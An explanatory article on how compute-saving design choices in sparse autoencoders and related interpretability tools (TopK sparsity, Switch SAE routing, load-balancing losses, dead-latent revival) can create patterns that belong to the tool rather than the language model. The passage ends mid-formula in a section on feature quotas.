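# How compute-saving design choices in interpretability and monitoring tools create structure the model lacks

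## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to add structure of its own?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. A widely used tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that rewrites each internal state of the model as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a long learned list. In one popular version, the researcher picks a number k in advance, say 32, and the SAE keeps the 32 strongest latents on every token (the word or piece of a word that the model handles at one step). A comma and the key term of a legal argument therefore both have 32 active latents. This uniform count comes from the researcher's choice of k, and would be 64 if k were 64.

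Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened the rule so that k, which the researcher still chooses, holds only on average over a batch of tokens. The number of latents per token then ranged from one to more than 80, with a cluster of very low counts on the marker that opens each text, where there is little to describe.

The number 32 obviously comes from the tool's design and not from the language model. Other design choices have effects that are harder to recognize, such as latents that fall into neat groups, a concept that seems to be located at one layer, or a difference between two models. Researchers make most of these choices to save computation, and readers need a way to tell which patterns come from the model.

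### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The activation at a layer is the vector the model has computed there for one token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this vector has 4,096 entries.

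Most single units inside such a network are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that features can all sit at right angles only if there are no more of them than dimensions. Beyond that, their directions in activation space must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a small network that had to store five input features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as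 two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so the network can tolerate the overlap.

"Feature" refers to what the model stores. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property humans understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron) and used the last, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature can be defined more loosely as a variable that the model itself represents or uses. A latent is an entry in the tool's list, and it may or may not match a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, so *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two terms separate to avoid confusion.

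### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. Its encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a rule $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. What remains is the list of latent activations $z$. Its decoder stores one direction per latent and adds these up, each weighted by its entry in $z$, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

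Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss. In the classic version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total latent activation, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The dictionary is the full set of latents, and its width is the number of latents, usually many times the length of $x$.

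In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and trained on reconstruction error alone. They used TopK, the rule from the opening example, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Neither loss has a term for whether a latent matches a feature. Researchers hope that sparse, accurate reconstruction will produce latents that do, but this isn't guaranteed. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct any activation perfectly by filling the space densely with latents, and would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

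### How researchers score a dictionary

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, the scores are indirect. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time.

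A high share of explained variance can mislead in at least two ways. First, an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Second, most of the variance can lie in a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on a Qwen model in which one direction carries about 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

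The automated interpretability score measures whether a latent has a meaning a person could state. A language model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a short description. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the latent will fire on other texts. In the simulation variant, it predicts a strength from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In the detection variant, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), it predicts only whether a whole passage activates the latent. Detection takes less compute and is a more lenient test, since the description need not pick out the right word.

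Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored too well, because it covered every case where the unit fired and the scoring gave too little weight to cases where "stop" appeared and the unit didn't fire. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores. Even a perfect score shows only that a description predicts when a latent fires, not that the language model uses anything like what it describes. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four claims in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies: that a dictionary recovers the true structure, that its latents have meanings that can be stated, that an explanation built on them follows the model's own computation, and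 that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the others.

### Why cost drives the design

Dictionaries take a lot of compute and storage, mainly because they are wide and because researchers usually train a separate one for each layer. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total, to cover every layer and sub-layer of two Gemma 2 models. This took more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of disk for stored activations. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports using about 110 petabytes of storage and training more than a trillion parameters.

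Running the tools also takes a lot of compute. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides an SAE for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, each with about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 stay active. To find the strongest 50, the encoder has to compute all 65,000. This takes roughly 270 million multiplications per token at one layer and nearly 10 billion across all 36. The model itself needs about 8 billion, because it uses each of its roughly 8 billion parameters about once per token.

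Hence the economies, which reach beyond SAEs to the systems that watch a model for signs of trouble:

- A router sends each activation to one small sub-dictionary, called an expert, and the SAE computes only that expert's latents.
- A load-balancing loss pushes the router to use all experts equally, so that no expert takes up memory and sits idle.
- A fixed k spares the trial runs it takes to find a $\lambda$ that gives the wanted sparsity.
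- A narrow dictionary needs less memory and fewer multiplications, in proportion to its width.
- A separate dictionary for each layer can train on one layer's activations at a time.
- A crosscoder, one dictionary with shared latents for two models, saves training two dictionaries and matching them afterwards.
- A cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what a layer computes and also writes to later layers, shortens the circuits a researcher has to trace, because one latent can replace a chain of near-copies.
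- A probe, a small classifier on activations the model has computed anyway, adds very little per token, and a staged monitor sends only suspicious cases on to an expensive checker.

### Two tests, and why neither is proof

A tool-induced regularity is a pattern in a tool's output that comes from the tool's design rather than from the model. A researcher can check for one by changing a single design setting while keeping the model and data fixed, or by randomising the model's weights. The tool is suspect if the pattern changes in the first test or survives the second. The count of 32 is suspect on both tests, because it changes with k and would still be 32 on an untrained network.

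Most patterns are less clear-cut. Suppose a latent appears under one activation rule and vanishes under another. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each rule amounts to an assumption about how concepts lie in activation space. JumpReLU, which keeps every latent above a learned threshold, suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ by angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. Swapping the rules can therefore bring real concepts into view and hide others, so the vanishing latent may have matched a feature all along. (This is a practical worry. Of the five public SAE suites compared in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two use TopK and three JumpReLU, so someone who compares a Llama model with a Gemma model using ready-made dictionaries is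 also comparing two rules.)

A pattern that holds under every setting may still come from the tool, because it may rest on something all the settings share. Even BatchTopK, which looks more cautious than TopK, makes an assumption about the data. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that using it is equivalent to assuming that the number of active latents on one token is independent of the number on any other, which is an odd assumption for neighbouring words in a sentence.

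Randomising the model's weights does not always reveal where a pattern comes from. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) points out that an untrained network may still pass along much of the structure of its input, so a pattern that survives randomisation may come from the text. The tool may also be responsible for a pattern that disappears. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary by how much the model's predictions suffered without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second dictionary that differed only in its random seed. These latents rebuild a dominant direction in GPT-2's activations. The direction is a real product of GPT-2's training, but which latents rebuild it depends on the dictionary's seed. A model with random weights would presumably lack the direction and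 therefore the unstable latents, so a researcher who relied on this test alone would wrongly attribute those latents to GPT-2.

### Omission, addition, data, and a lucky fit

A tool can miss a feature that is really there. *A is for Absorption* (2024) contains a toy case with 12 features at right angles to one another, in which a "child" feature is present only when its "parent" is, as "dog" implies "animal". Training a BatchTopK dictionary with k = 2 favours using fewer active latents, and if the child's latent points partly in the parent's direction, it can represent both features by itself. The child's latent therefore absorbs some of the parent, and the parent's latent becomes inactive or weaker when the child is present. Someone reading the output would conclude that "animal" was absent when "dog" was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey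 of the field, count absorption among the standard failure modes of SAEs, along with duplicated latents and instability across seeds.

An interpretability tool can also add structure that the model lacks. Some concepts seem to lie along a continuous curve or surface in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can handle such a shape by tiling it, with each latent covering one stretch. If the model stored a person's age along a curve, the SAE might contain one latent for the twenties and another for the thirties. The SAE would have added the border at thirty to the model's continuous curve, and a different k or dictionary width might well move it.

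Other patterns come from the text. For example, a latent might fire only on "Tuesday". The model's first step looks up the same vector for that token every time, so an SAE can learn this latent from any network that lets the vector through, trained or not. The latent accurately detects the token, but it isn't evidence of anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models do tend to concentrate on one or a few tokens.

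Sometimes the tool's assumption is true or close to true. In a simpler version of their synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues gave all 3,200 features the same chance of being active, so that 20 were active on average, and also set the SAEs' sparsity to 20. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, the more flexible rule, recovered only 3 of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's hard limit on the number of active features per sample, which gives training fewer other decompositions to settle on. TopK did this well even though its assumption was only approximately true, since with independent features the true count would vary by four or five from sample to sample. When they made some features common and most rare, with the average still at 20, TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The rule and the value of k were the same in both runs, and the researchers could see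 the difference only because they had put the features in the data themselves.

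## Are the groups found by a routed dictionary groups in the model?

A routed dictionary divides its latents into experts, and a router picks one or a few of them to describe each activation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) builds such a dictionary for GPT-2 small, which has no experts of its own and uses all its weights on every token. The division into 16 or 64 groups therefore starts as a design choice in the tool. But the router learns from GPT-2's activations, so its groups might still match a real grouping of GPT-2's features.

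### One expert per token

The design borrows from mixture-of-experts language models, which hold many alternative sub-networks at a layer and run only a few of them on any token. A Switch SAE splits its $M$ latents evenly among $N$ experts, so each expert is a small TopK dictionary with $M/N$ latents. For an activation $x$, the router computes one score per expert and passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

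$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{router}(x - b_{router})\big)$$

The expert with the highest probability, $i^*$, handles the activation, and the SAE skips all the others. The chosen expert keeps its k strongest latents, adds up their decoder directions, and multiplies the sum by its own probability:

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\; W^{dec}_{i^*}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{enc}_{i^*}(x - b_{pre})\big) + b_{pre}$$

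All experts share the offset $b_{pre}$. Multiplying by the probability makes the router trainable, although it shrinks the reconstruction whenever the router is unsure. A small change to the router's weights usually doesn't change which expert is picked, so without the probability in the output, training couldn't use the error to adjust those weights. With it, the error changes smoothly as the weights change.

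The reconstruction error and the load-balancing loss shape the groups during training. Neither measures whether GPT-2 groups its features the same way.

The saving is easy to work out. If $d$ is the length of $x$, an unrouted TopK dictionary has $2Md$ weights to apply to each token, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. A Switch SAE needs $dN$ for the router and $2Md/N$ for the chosen expert. With $d = 768$ (as in GPT-2 small), $M = 24{,}576$ and $N = 16$, the ratio is

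$$\frac{2Md}{dN + 2Md/N} = \frac{37{,}748{,}736}{12{,}288 + 2{,}359{,}296} \approx 15.9$$

The router uses so little compute here that 16 experts reduce the total almost sixteenfold. Adding experts keeps reducing compute until their number reaches $N = \sqrt{2M}$, about 222 for this dictionary. Beyond that, the larger router adds more compute than the smaller experts save. With 222 experts, each would have only about 111 latents to describe everything in the activations it receives.

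### Why experts need copies of the same latent

Suppose one expert handles court rulings and another handles recipes. Both kinds of text contain plural nouns. If only the court expert has a latent for plurals, reconstructions of recipes will lack that information, so training pushes each expert to learn its own.

Dividing the features among the experts differently wouldn't solve this, because copies are avoidable only if features in different experts never occur together. "Plural" occurs with "verdict" in some activations and with "flour" in others, so all three would have to share an expert, along with every feature that ever occurs with "verdict" or "flour". Following these links soon puts nearly every feature into one expert, which eliminates the compute savings.

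Some features of language models make such a clean split very unlikely. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, including some that track position in a sentence or part of speech. To check whether these came from SAE training, they removed the directions of the frequent latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect, so the frequent latents reflect something in the model's activations. Features like these would appear in the inputs of practically every expert. They also found that the most frequent latents mostly come in pairs that point in opposite directions. One direction in the model could therefore take up two latents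 per expert, or 32 in a dictionary with 16 experts.

Mudide and colleagues looked for copies in dictionaries trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch SAE's decoder vectors had a near-copy with a similarity above 0.9, an angle of less than 26 degrees. That would be roughly 1,200 to 2,500 vectors in a dictionary of 24,576 latents. The TopK dictionary had none. Whole experts also resembled one another more than random blocks of vectors do; random blocks score about 0.2.

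The 0.9 cut-off probably misses some copies, because each expert can adapt its version to the inputs it receives. These adapted copies could easily mislead. For example, a plural latent in the court expert can only fire on plurals in court rulings, so an automated description of it would reasonably be "plural nouns in legal texts". But GPT-2 may have only a general concept of plurals, which the router has split across experts.

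Routing can also make similar tokens look unrelated. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted how many active latents each pair of 13,500 verb tokens shared in dictionaries with 64 experts. With one expert active per token, most pairs shared none. Xu and colleagues attribute this to duplicated latents, but part of it is due to routing itself, because two tokens sent to different experts can't share a latent, however much their activations overlap. If tokens were spread evenly across the 64 experts, regardless of what verbs have in common, 63 out of 64 pairs would be split between experts and so share no latents.

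### Clusters in a t-SNE plot

t-SNE is a method for drawing vectors with hundreds of dimensions as points on a plane, keeping near neighbours together where it can. Mudide and colleagues applied it to a Switch SAE with about 65,000 latents in eight experts. The encoder vectors clustered by expert, but the decoder vectors did not.

The encoder vectors form eight groups, the number the researchers chose for $N$, but the decoder vectors don't form these groups. The decoder vectors are the better guide to what GPT-2 represents, because each is the direction that its latent adds back into GPT-2's activation space, while an encoder vector mainly determines when a latent fires. The encoder plot alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 sorts its concepts into eight families. The encoder vectors probably group by expert because each is applied only to the activations the router sends to its expert.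 Activations sent to the same expert have something in common, and all the encoder vectors in that expert can adjust to it in the same way.

The plotting method has distortions of its own. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the strength of the clusters in the data can't always be inferred from the plot. For each point $i$, t-SNE starts by giving every other point $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, which shrinks as the squared distance $D_{ij}$ between them grows, at a rate set by $\sigma_i$. Dividing by the sum of these weights gives the probability that $j$ is a neighbour of $i$:

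$$w_{ij} = e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad P_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Clusters that are far apart therefore produce the same plot as clusters that are barely distinguishable, if the two sets of squared distances differ only by a constant.

This matters for dictionaries because their vectors are often nearly at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. If vectors in the same expert have a similarity of 0.05 and vectors in different experts have 0, the squared distances are 1.9 and 2.0, a difference of only 5%. Subtracting 1.9 from both leaves the plot unchanged, so t-SNE draws the same plot as it would if all the vectors in an expert were at a single point, well away from the other experts.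 Bergam and colleagues also prove that when all distances are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can produce any plot that t-SNE can draw.

In their theorems, the data can have almost as many dimensions as points, while the 65,000 latents share 768 dimensions, so the theorems don't prove that the GPT-2 plot is misleading. Earlier theoretical work also established that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters when the data contains them. The encoder vectors probably differ somewhat by expert. Comparing average similarities within and between experts would measure this difference better than the plot does.

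### Activating several experts

Activating more than one expert per token could avoid these forced copies. A latent for plurals could then belong to one expert that is active alongside the court expert or the recipe expert. Xu and colleagues' Scale SAE does this. The router selects, for example, two experts out of 64, and the k strongest latents across both stay active. The reconstruction is the sum of the experts' outputs, each weighted by its router probability.

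Scale SAE's second change to the encoder is to multiply each encoder vector's deviation from its expert's average vector by a learned factor. This factor always came out above 1 in training, which makes the latents within an expert less alike.

Xu and colleagues report that their method has 24% lower reconstruction error than existing routed SAEs and 99% less redundancy, measured as the share of latents whose similarity to another latent is above 0.9. Most of the improvement in error came from activating two experts instead of one, and activating more than two added little.

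Their results for the Switch SAE, however, disagree with the original ones. Mudide and colleagues found that it beats TopK when both use the same number of operations. Xu and colleagues also matched the operations and found that it doesn't. The sizes they matched were very different:

| Comparison | Latents in TopK | Latents in Switch SAE | Latents per expert | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
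| Mudide and colleagues, equal operations | $M$ | $2M$ to $8M$, in 2 to 8 experts | $M$ | Switch |
| Mudide and colleagues, equal width | 24,576 | 24,576, in 16 to 128 experts | 1,536 to 192 | TopK |
| Xu and colleagues, equal operations | 768 | 24,576, in 32 experts | 768 | Switch no better |

On GPT-2 small, a Switch SAE did not comfortably beat a TopK dictionary with 768 latents, even though it had 32 times as many latents and the TopK dictionary had no more latents than the activation has dimensions. Each of the Switch SAE's experts also has only 768 latents, and copies of shared features take up a larger share of a narrow expert than of a wide one. If 400 features occurred in the inputs of every expert, their copies would fill over half of an expert with 768 latents but less than 2% of one with 24,576. Xu and colleagues also attribute the result to redundancy. Training may also have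 contributed, because their own version with a single active expert was unstable.

Mudide and colleagues have a reply to the middle row of the table, which is that the gap between Switch and TopK at equal width shrinks with scale. That makes sense if the number of experts stays the same while the dictionary grows, because each expert gets wider and the copies take up a smaller share of it. It is less clear that the gap would keep closing if researchers added experts in proportion to the width, which they'd want to do to save compute. Even if the gap closed completely, this would show only that the Switch SAE reconstructs activations as well as TopK does, and its experts could still be arbitrary divisions of GPT-2's features.

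### Do specialised experts match the model's own groups?

Xu and colleagues describe the experts in Scale SAE as better specialised because latents resemble others in the same expert but not those in different experts. As further evidence, they ran 1,500 past-tense verbs through the dictionary and found that a few experts handled most of them. When only one expert was active per token, the verbs were spread evenly across the experts.

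I expect almost any method that sorts activations by similarity to pass both tests, including one that cuts a smooth range of activations into 64 neighbouring regions. The tests compare the experts only with each other, not with anything in GPT-2. The experts are also rather loosely specialised. For the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, expert 0 supplied latents for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits, while expert 50 supplied two latents for the company Apple. Xu and colleagues list both the mixture and the duplicate latent as limitations.

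A fairer way to look for groups in a model is to leave out the router. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, which shares three authors with the Switch SAE paper, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They recorded which latents fired within the same 256 tokens across 50,000 documents and grouped them on that basis alone. Latents in the same group also tended to have similar decoder directions, and the match was far stronger than with shuffled group labels or random directions. Splitting the latents in two gave a code-and-mathematics group and an English group, and a three-way split mostly divided the English group into dialogue and scientific papers.

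This is decent evidence for some coarse grouping, but the researchers chose the number of groups here too, and they didn't repeat the analysis on a randomised model. Code and English prose use quite different tokens, so part of the match may come from the text rather than from anything Gemma learned.

Mixture-of-experts models do have real groups, their experts, but these don't divide neatly by topic. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert in one layer, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted when the model's router would choose it, then sorted the descriptions of all these latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled a single topic, its 20 latents would fall into one cluster, while 20 random latents would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters per expert, and 10.8 in a second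 model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The method may overstate the variety a little, because it let each latent count for only one expert, but both averages are far above the 1 expected for single-topic experts.

One proposed explanation, also given for superposition, is that features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. If that is right, one topic per expert is the wrong standard for judging whether a tool has found a model's groups. A dictionary whose experts each covered only one topic would resemble gpt-oss-20b less than one whose experts mixed topics.

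For a mixture-of-experts model, a dictionary can also simply reuse the model's own groups. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own set of 512 latents. The model's router picks eight experts for each token, and the dictionary uses the eight matching sets. It explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs. When they trained the same architecture but reshuffled which set went with which expert for every text, this fell to 0.387. A third dictionary ignored the experts' identities but could choose among 16 times as many latents per token, and it reached 0.481. (The dictionary with the model's own groups needed far fewer encoder operations than this wide one, yet took about 10% longer to train.)

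The model's groups are useful to a dictionary, but some of the benefit may be trivial. Each expert's output can occupy at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down where the output lies. Bistras and Johnson have not yet tried a learned router over the same 128 sets. In this model, that experiment would show directly whether the learned router groups tokens the way the model does. If it reconstructed the outputs just as well with quite different groups, good reconstruction would not be evidence that a Switch SAE's experts correspond to anything in GPT-2.

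## What does load balancing do to the sizes of groups and the frequencies of features?

Suppose a Switch SAE with 16 experts sends about 6% of GPT-2's activations to each of them. The even split might look like a fact about GPT-2, but training includes a penalty for uneven use. Mudide and colleagues add this load-balancing loss to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

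Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of activations in a batch that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ across the batch. The router is trained through $P_i$, as it is through the probability in the Switch SAE's output, because $f_i$ is only a count of assignments. Training pushes $P_i$ down hardest for the experts that receive the most activations.

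Without a load-balancing loss, routers tend to use only a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, as Lasy and colleagues note for mixture-of-experts language models. For very large dictionaries, Mudide and colleagues suggest running each expert on its own GPU. Uneven use then also wastes time, because the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one. If one of four experts receives 70% of the activations, each step takes up to 2.8 times as long as it would with equal shares.

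### A worked example

Say that a model's activations really do fall into four groups, which make up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the data, and that the router gives each group its own expert. If the router is confident, it assigns a probability near 1 to the expert it picks, so $P_i$ is about equal to $f_i$ and the loss is

$$4\,(0.7^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 2.08$$

Equal shares would give $4 \times 4 \times 0.25^2 = 1$, the lowest value a confident router can reach. To equalize the shares, the router has to move 45% of all activations out of the large group's expert. If it moved 15% to each of the other three, 60% of the activations in each of those experts would come from the large group. Someone who described the experts from typical examples might well report four variants of the large group and miss the small groups.

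Mudide and colleagues multiply the load-balancing loss by $3d$, which is 2,304 for GPT-2 small ($d = 768$). Evening out the shares therefore lowers this term by $2{,}304 \times 1.08 \approx 2{,}488$ per activation. The total loss falls unless the squared reconstruction error rises by more than that, an average of 3.24 per dimension.

The effect of balancing on a single activation is even stronger at first. With $f_i$ held fixed, sending an activation to the busy expert adds $2{,}304 \times 4 \times 0.7 \approx 6{,}451$ to the loss, while sending it to a small one adds about 922. Training will therefore push the router towards the small expert unless that expert's reconstruction error is higher by more than about 5,530. This gap shrinks as the shares even out and disappears when they are equal. Some imbalance can remain where one expert is much better than the others, and how much depends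 on the scale of the activations.

A load-balancing loss of 1 doesn't prove that the experts get equal shares of the activations. If the router gives every expert an average probability of $1/N$, the $N$ cancels and the loss is just the sum of the shares $f_i$, which is always 1. The loss is also close to 1 if one expert gets every activation with a probability only slightly above $1/N$. It can even fall below 1 when the shares are unequal. If one of two experts gets 60% of the activations at a probability of 0.51, and the other gets the rest at a probability of 1, the loss is 0.92. Measuring the sizes of the groups therefore requires counting the assignments.

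### Why reconstruction error can't settle the question

Mudide and colleagues trained Switch SAEs with 16 and 32 experts at eleven load-balancing weights, from $0.001d$ to $100d$. In the example above, the reward for evening out the shares would range from 0.8 to about 83,000. Yet the reconstruction error changed little across the sweep, and was lowest at $3d$ with both 16 and 32 experts.

Perhaps the shares changed a lot and the error didn't. Equal and unequal groups would then describe GPT-2's activations about equally well, so a low error would be no reason to believe in either. This is plausible because experts hold their own copies of common latents and can describe most of what the router sends them. Or perhaps the shares were nearly equal even at the lowest weight. That would be some evidence that equal groups suit the activations, but the evidence would come from the counts and not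 from the error. (The router probably didn't send everything to one expert even at $0.001d$. With 16 experts, this would have left only 1,536 of the 24,576 latents in use, and the error would presumably have risen a lot.)

### A test with known groups

Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, studied balancing on synthetic data with six clusters, each with its own linear rule from input to output. They fitted 16 experts to 10,000 points and counted a run as a success if the fitted distribution was very close to the true one. They used one version with equally large clusters and another in which five clusters had shares of about 39%, 26%, 17%, 11% and 7%, and the sixth was so rare that it would almost never appear.

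To measure how many experts the router used, they computed an effective number from the router's average shares $\bar\rho_i$:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i^2}$$

The effective number, $n_{eff}$, is 6 for six equal shares and 1.92 for shares of 70/10/10/10. For a confident router, the load-balancing loss is exactly $N/n_{eff}$, or 4/1.92 = 2.08 in the second case, so lowering the loss raises the effective number toward $N$. The experiment used a different penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the router's average shares and equal shares, which also pushes the shares toward equality.

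| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Effective experts, equal clusters (truth: 6) | Effective experts, skewed clusters (truth: 3.79) | Successful runs, equal / skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.09 | 3.82 | 100% / 85% |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | 100% / 85% |
| 0.4 to 1 | higher still | higher still | 25% to 45% |

The middle row is the most relevant to Switch SAEs. The fit succeeded as often with a mild penalty as with none, but the effective number for the skewed clusters was more than 40% too high. A researcher who judged the result by its fit would not have known that the group sizes were wrong.

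Stronger penalties made the fit fail more often, even when the true clusters were equal. This may be partly because six equal clusters can't fill 16 equal experts unless some expert takes points from two clusters, and these clusters were far apart. Candocia and colleagues also deleted the least used experts after training. Models trained without the penalty needed only about six experts, while strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

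GPT-2's activations may not form such clean clusters, and the two penalties aren't on the same scale, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how far off a Switch SAE's shares are. But they make it hard to treat equal shares as a finding when training rewarded them.

### Reviving dead latents

Researchers apply a similar pressure to single latents. In a wide dictionary, many latents never fire, but these dead latents still take up memory and the encoder still has to compute them. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports that 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million would be dead without countermeasures, and 7% were dead with them.

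The usual countermeasure is an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts to transcoders. It takes the error that the active latents leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and trains the strongest dead latents to reconstruct it. If $\hat{e}$ is their reconstruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{dead} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to a medical search system that represents each text as a single vector, and reports that this loss cut the number of dead latents from about 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Each text still activated 64 latents, so the activations were spread over more latents. The average living latent's firing rate fell from about 0.98% of texts to about 0.70%, although the texts and their vectors had not changed. *MetaSAEs* (2026) makes the more general point that any two BatchTopK dictionaries with the same width and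 k have the same average firing rate.

A latent for a rare feature can be counted as dead even when it works correctly. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a latent as dead after 10 million activations without firing. If a latent correctly matches a feature that occurs at random, on average once in 20 million tokens, there is about a 61% chance at any given moment that it has not fired in the last 10 million tokens. The auxiliary loss may then train it to reconstruct what the other latents miss, which could turn it into a latent for a more common feature.

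*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient training learns a dictionary entry more slowly the less often it is active. A dictionary trained without a load-balancing loss or other correction will therefore tend to underrepresent rare features.

The number of dead latents also doesn't reliably show whether a dictionary has found the right features. Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on synthetic data with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. BatchTopK had about 45 dead latents and the classic SAE had none, but BatchTopK matched the planted features better (0.73 against 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match).

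### Giving each latent a quota

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE ("feature" here means latent) fixes how often each latent fires. For each latent, it keeps the $m$ strongest tokens in a batch, whereas TopK keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token. No latent can die, because every latent fires in every batch.

In the simplest version, every latent has the same quota of tokens per batch. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens and let the average latent fire on 0.8% of them, or about 12 tokens. With equal quotas, a latent for commas and a latent for a rare disease would each fire on about 12 tokens, even if the batch contained 80 commas and no mention of the disease. How often a latent fires in such a dictionary therefore doesn't measure how often its feature occurs in the text.

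Ayonrinde's preferred version has unequal quotas. If $i$ is a latent's rank by frequency, its quota is

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

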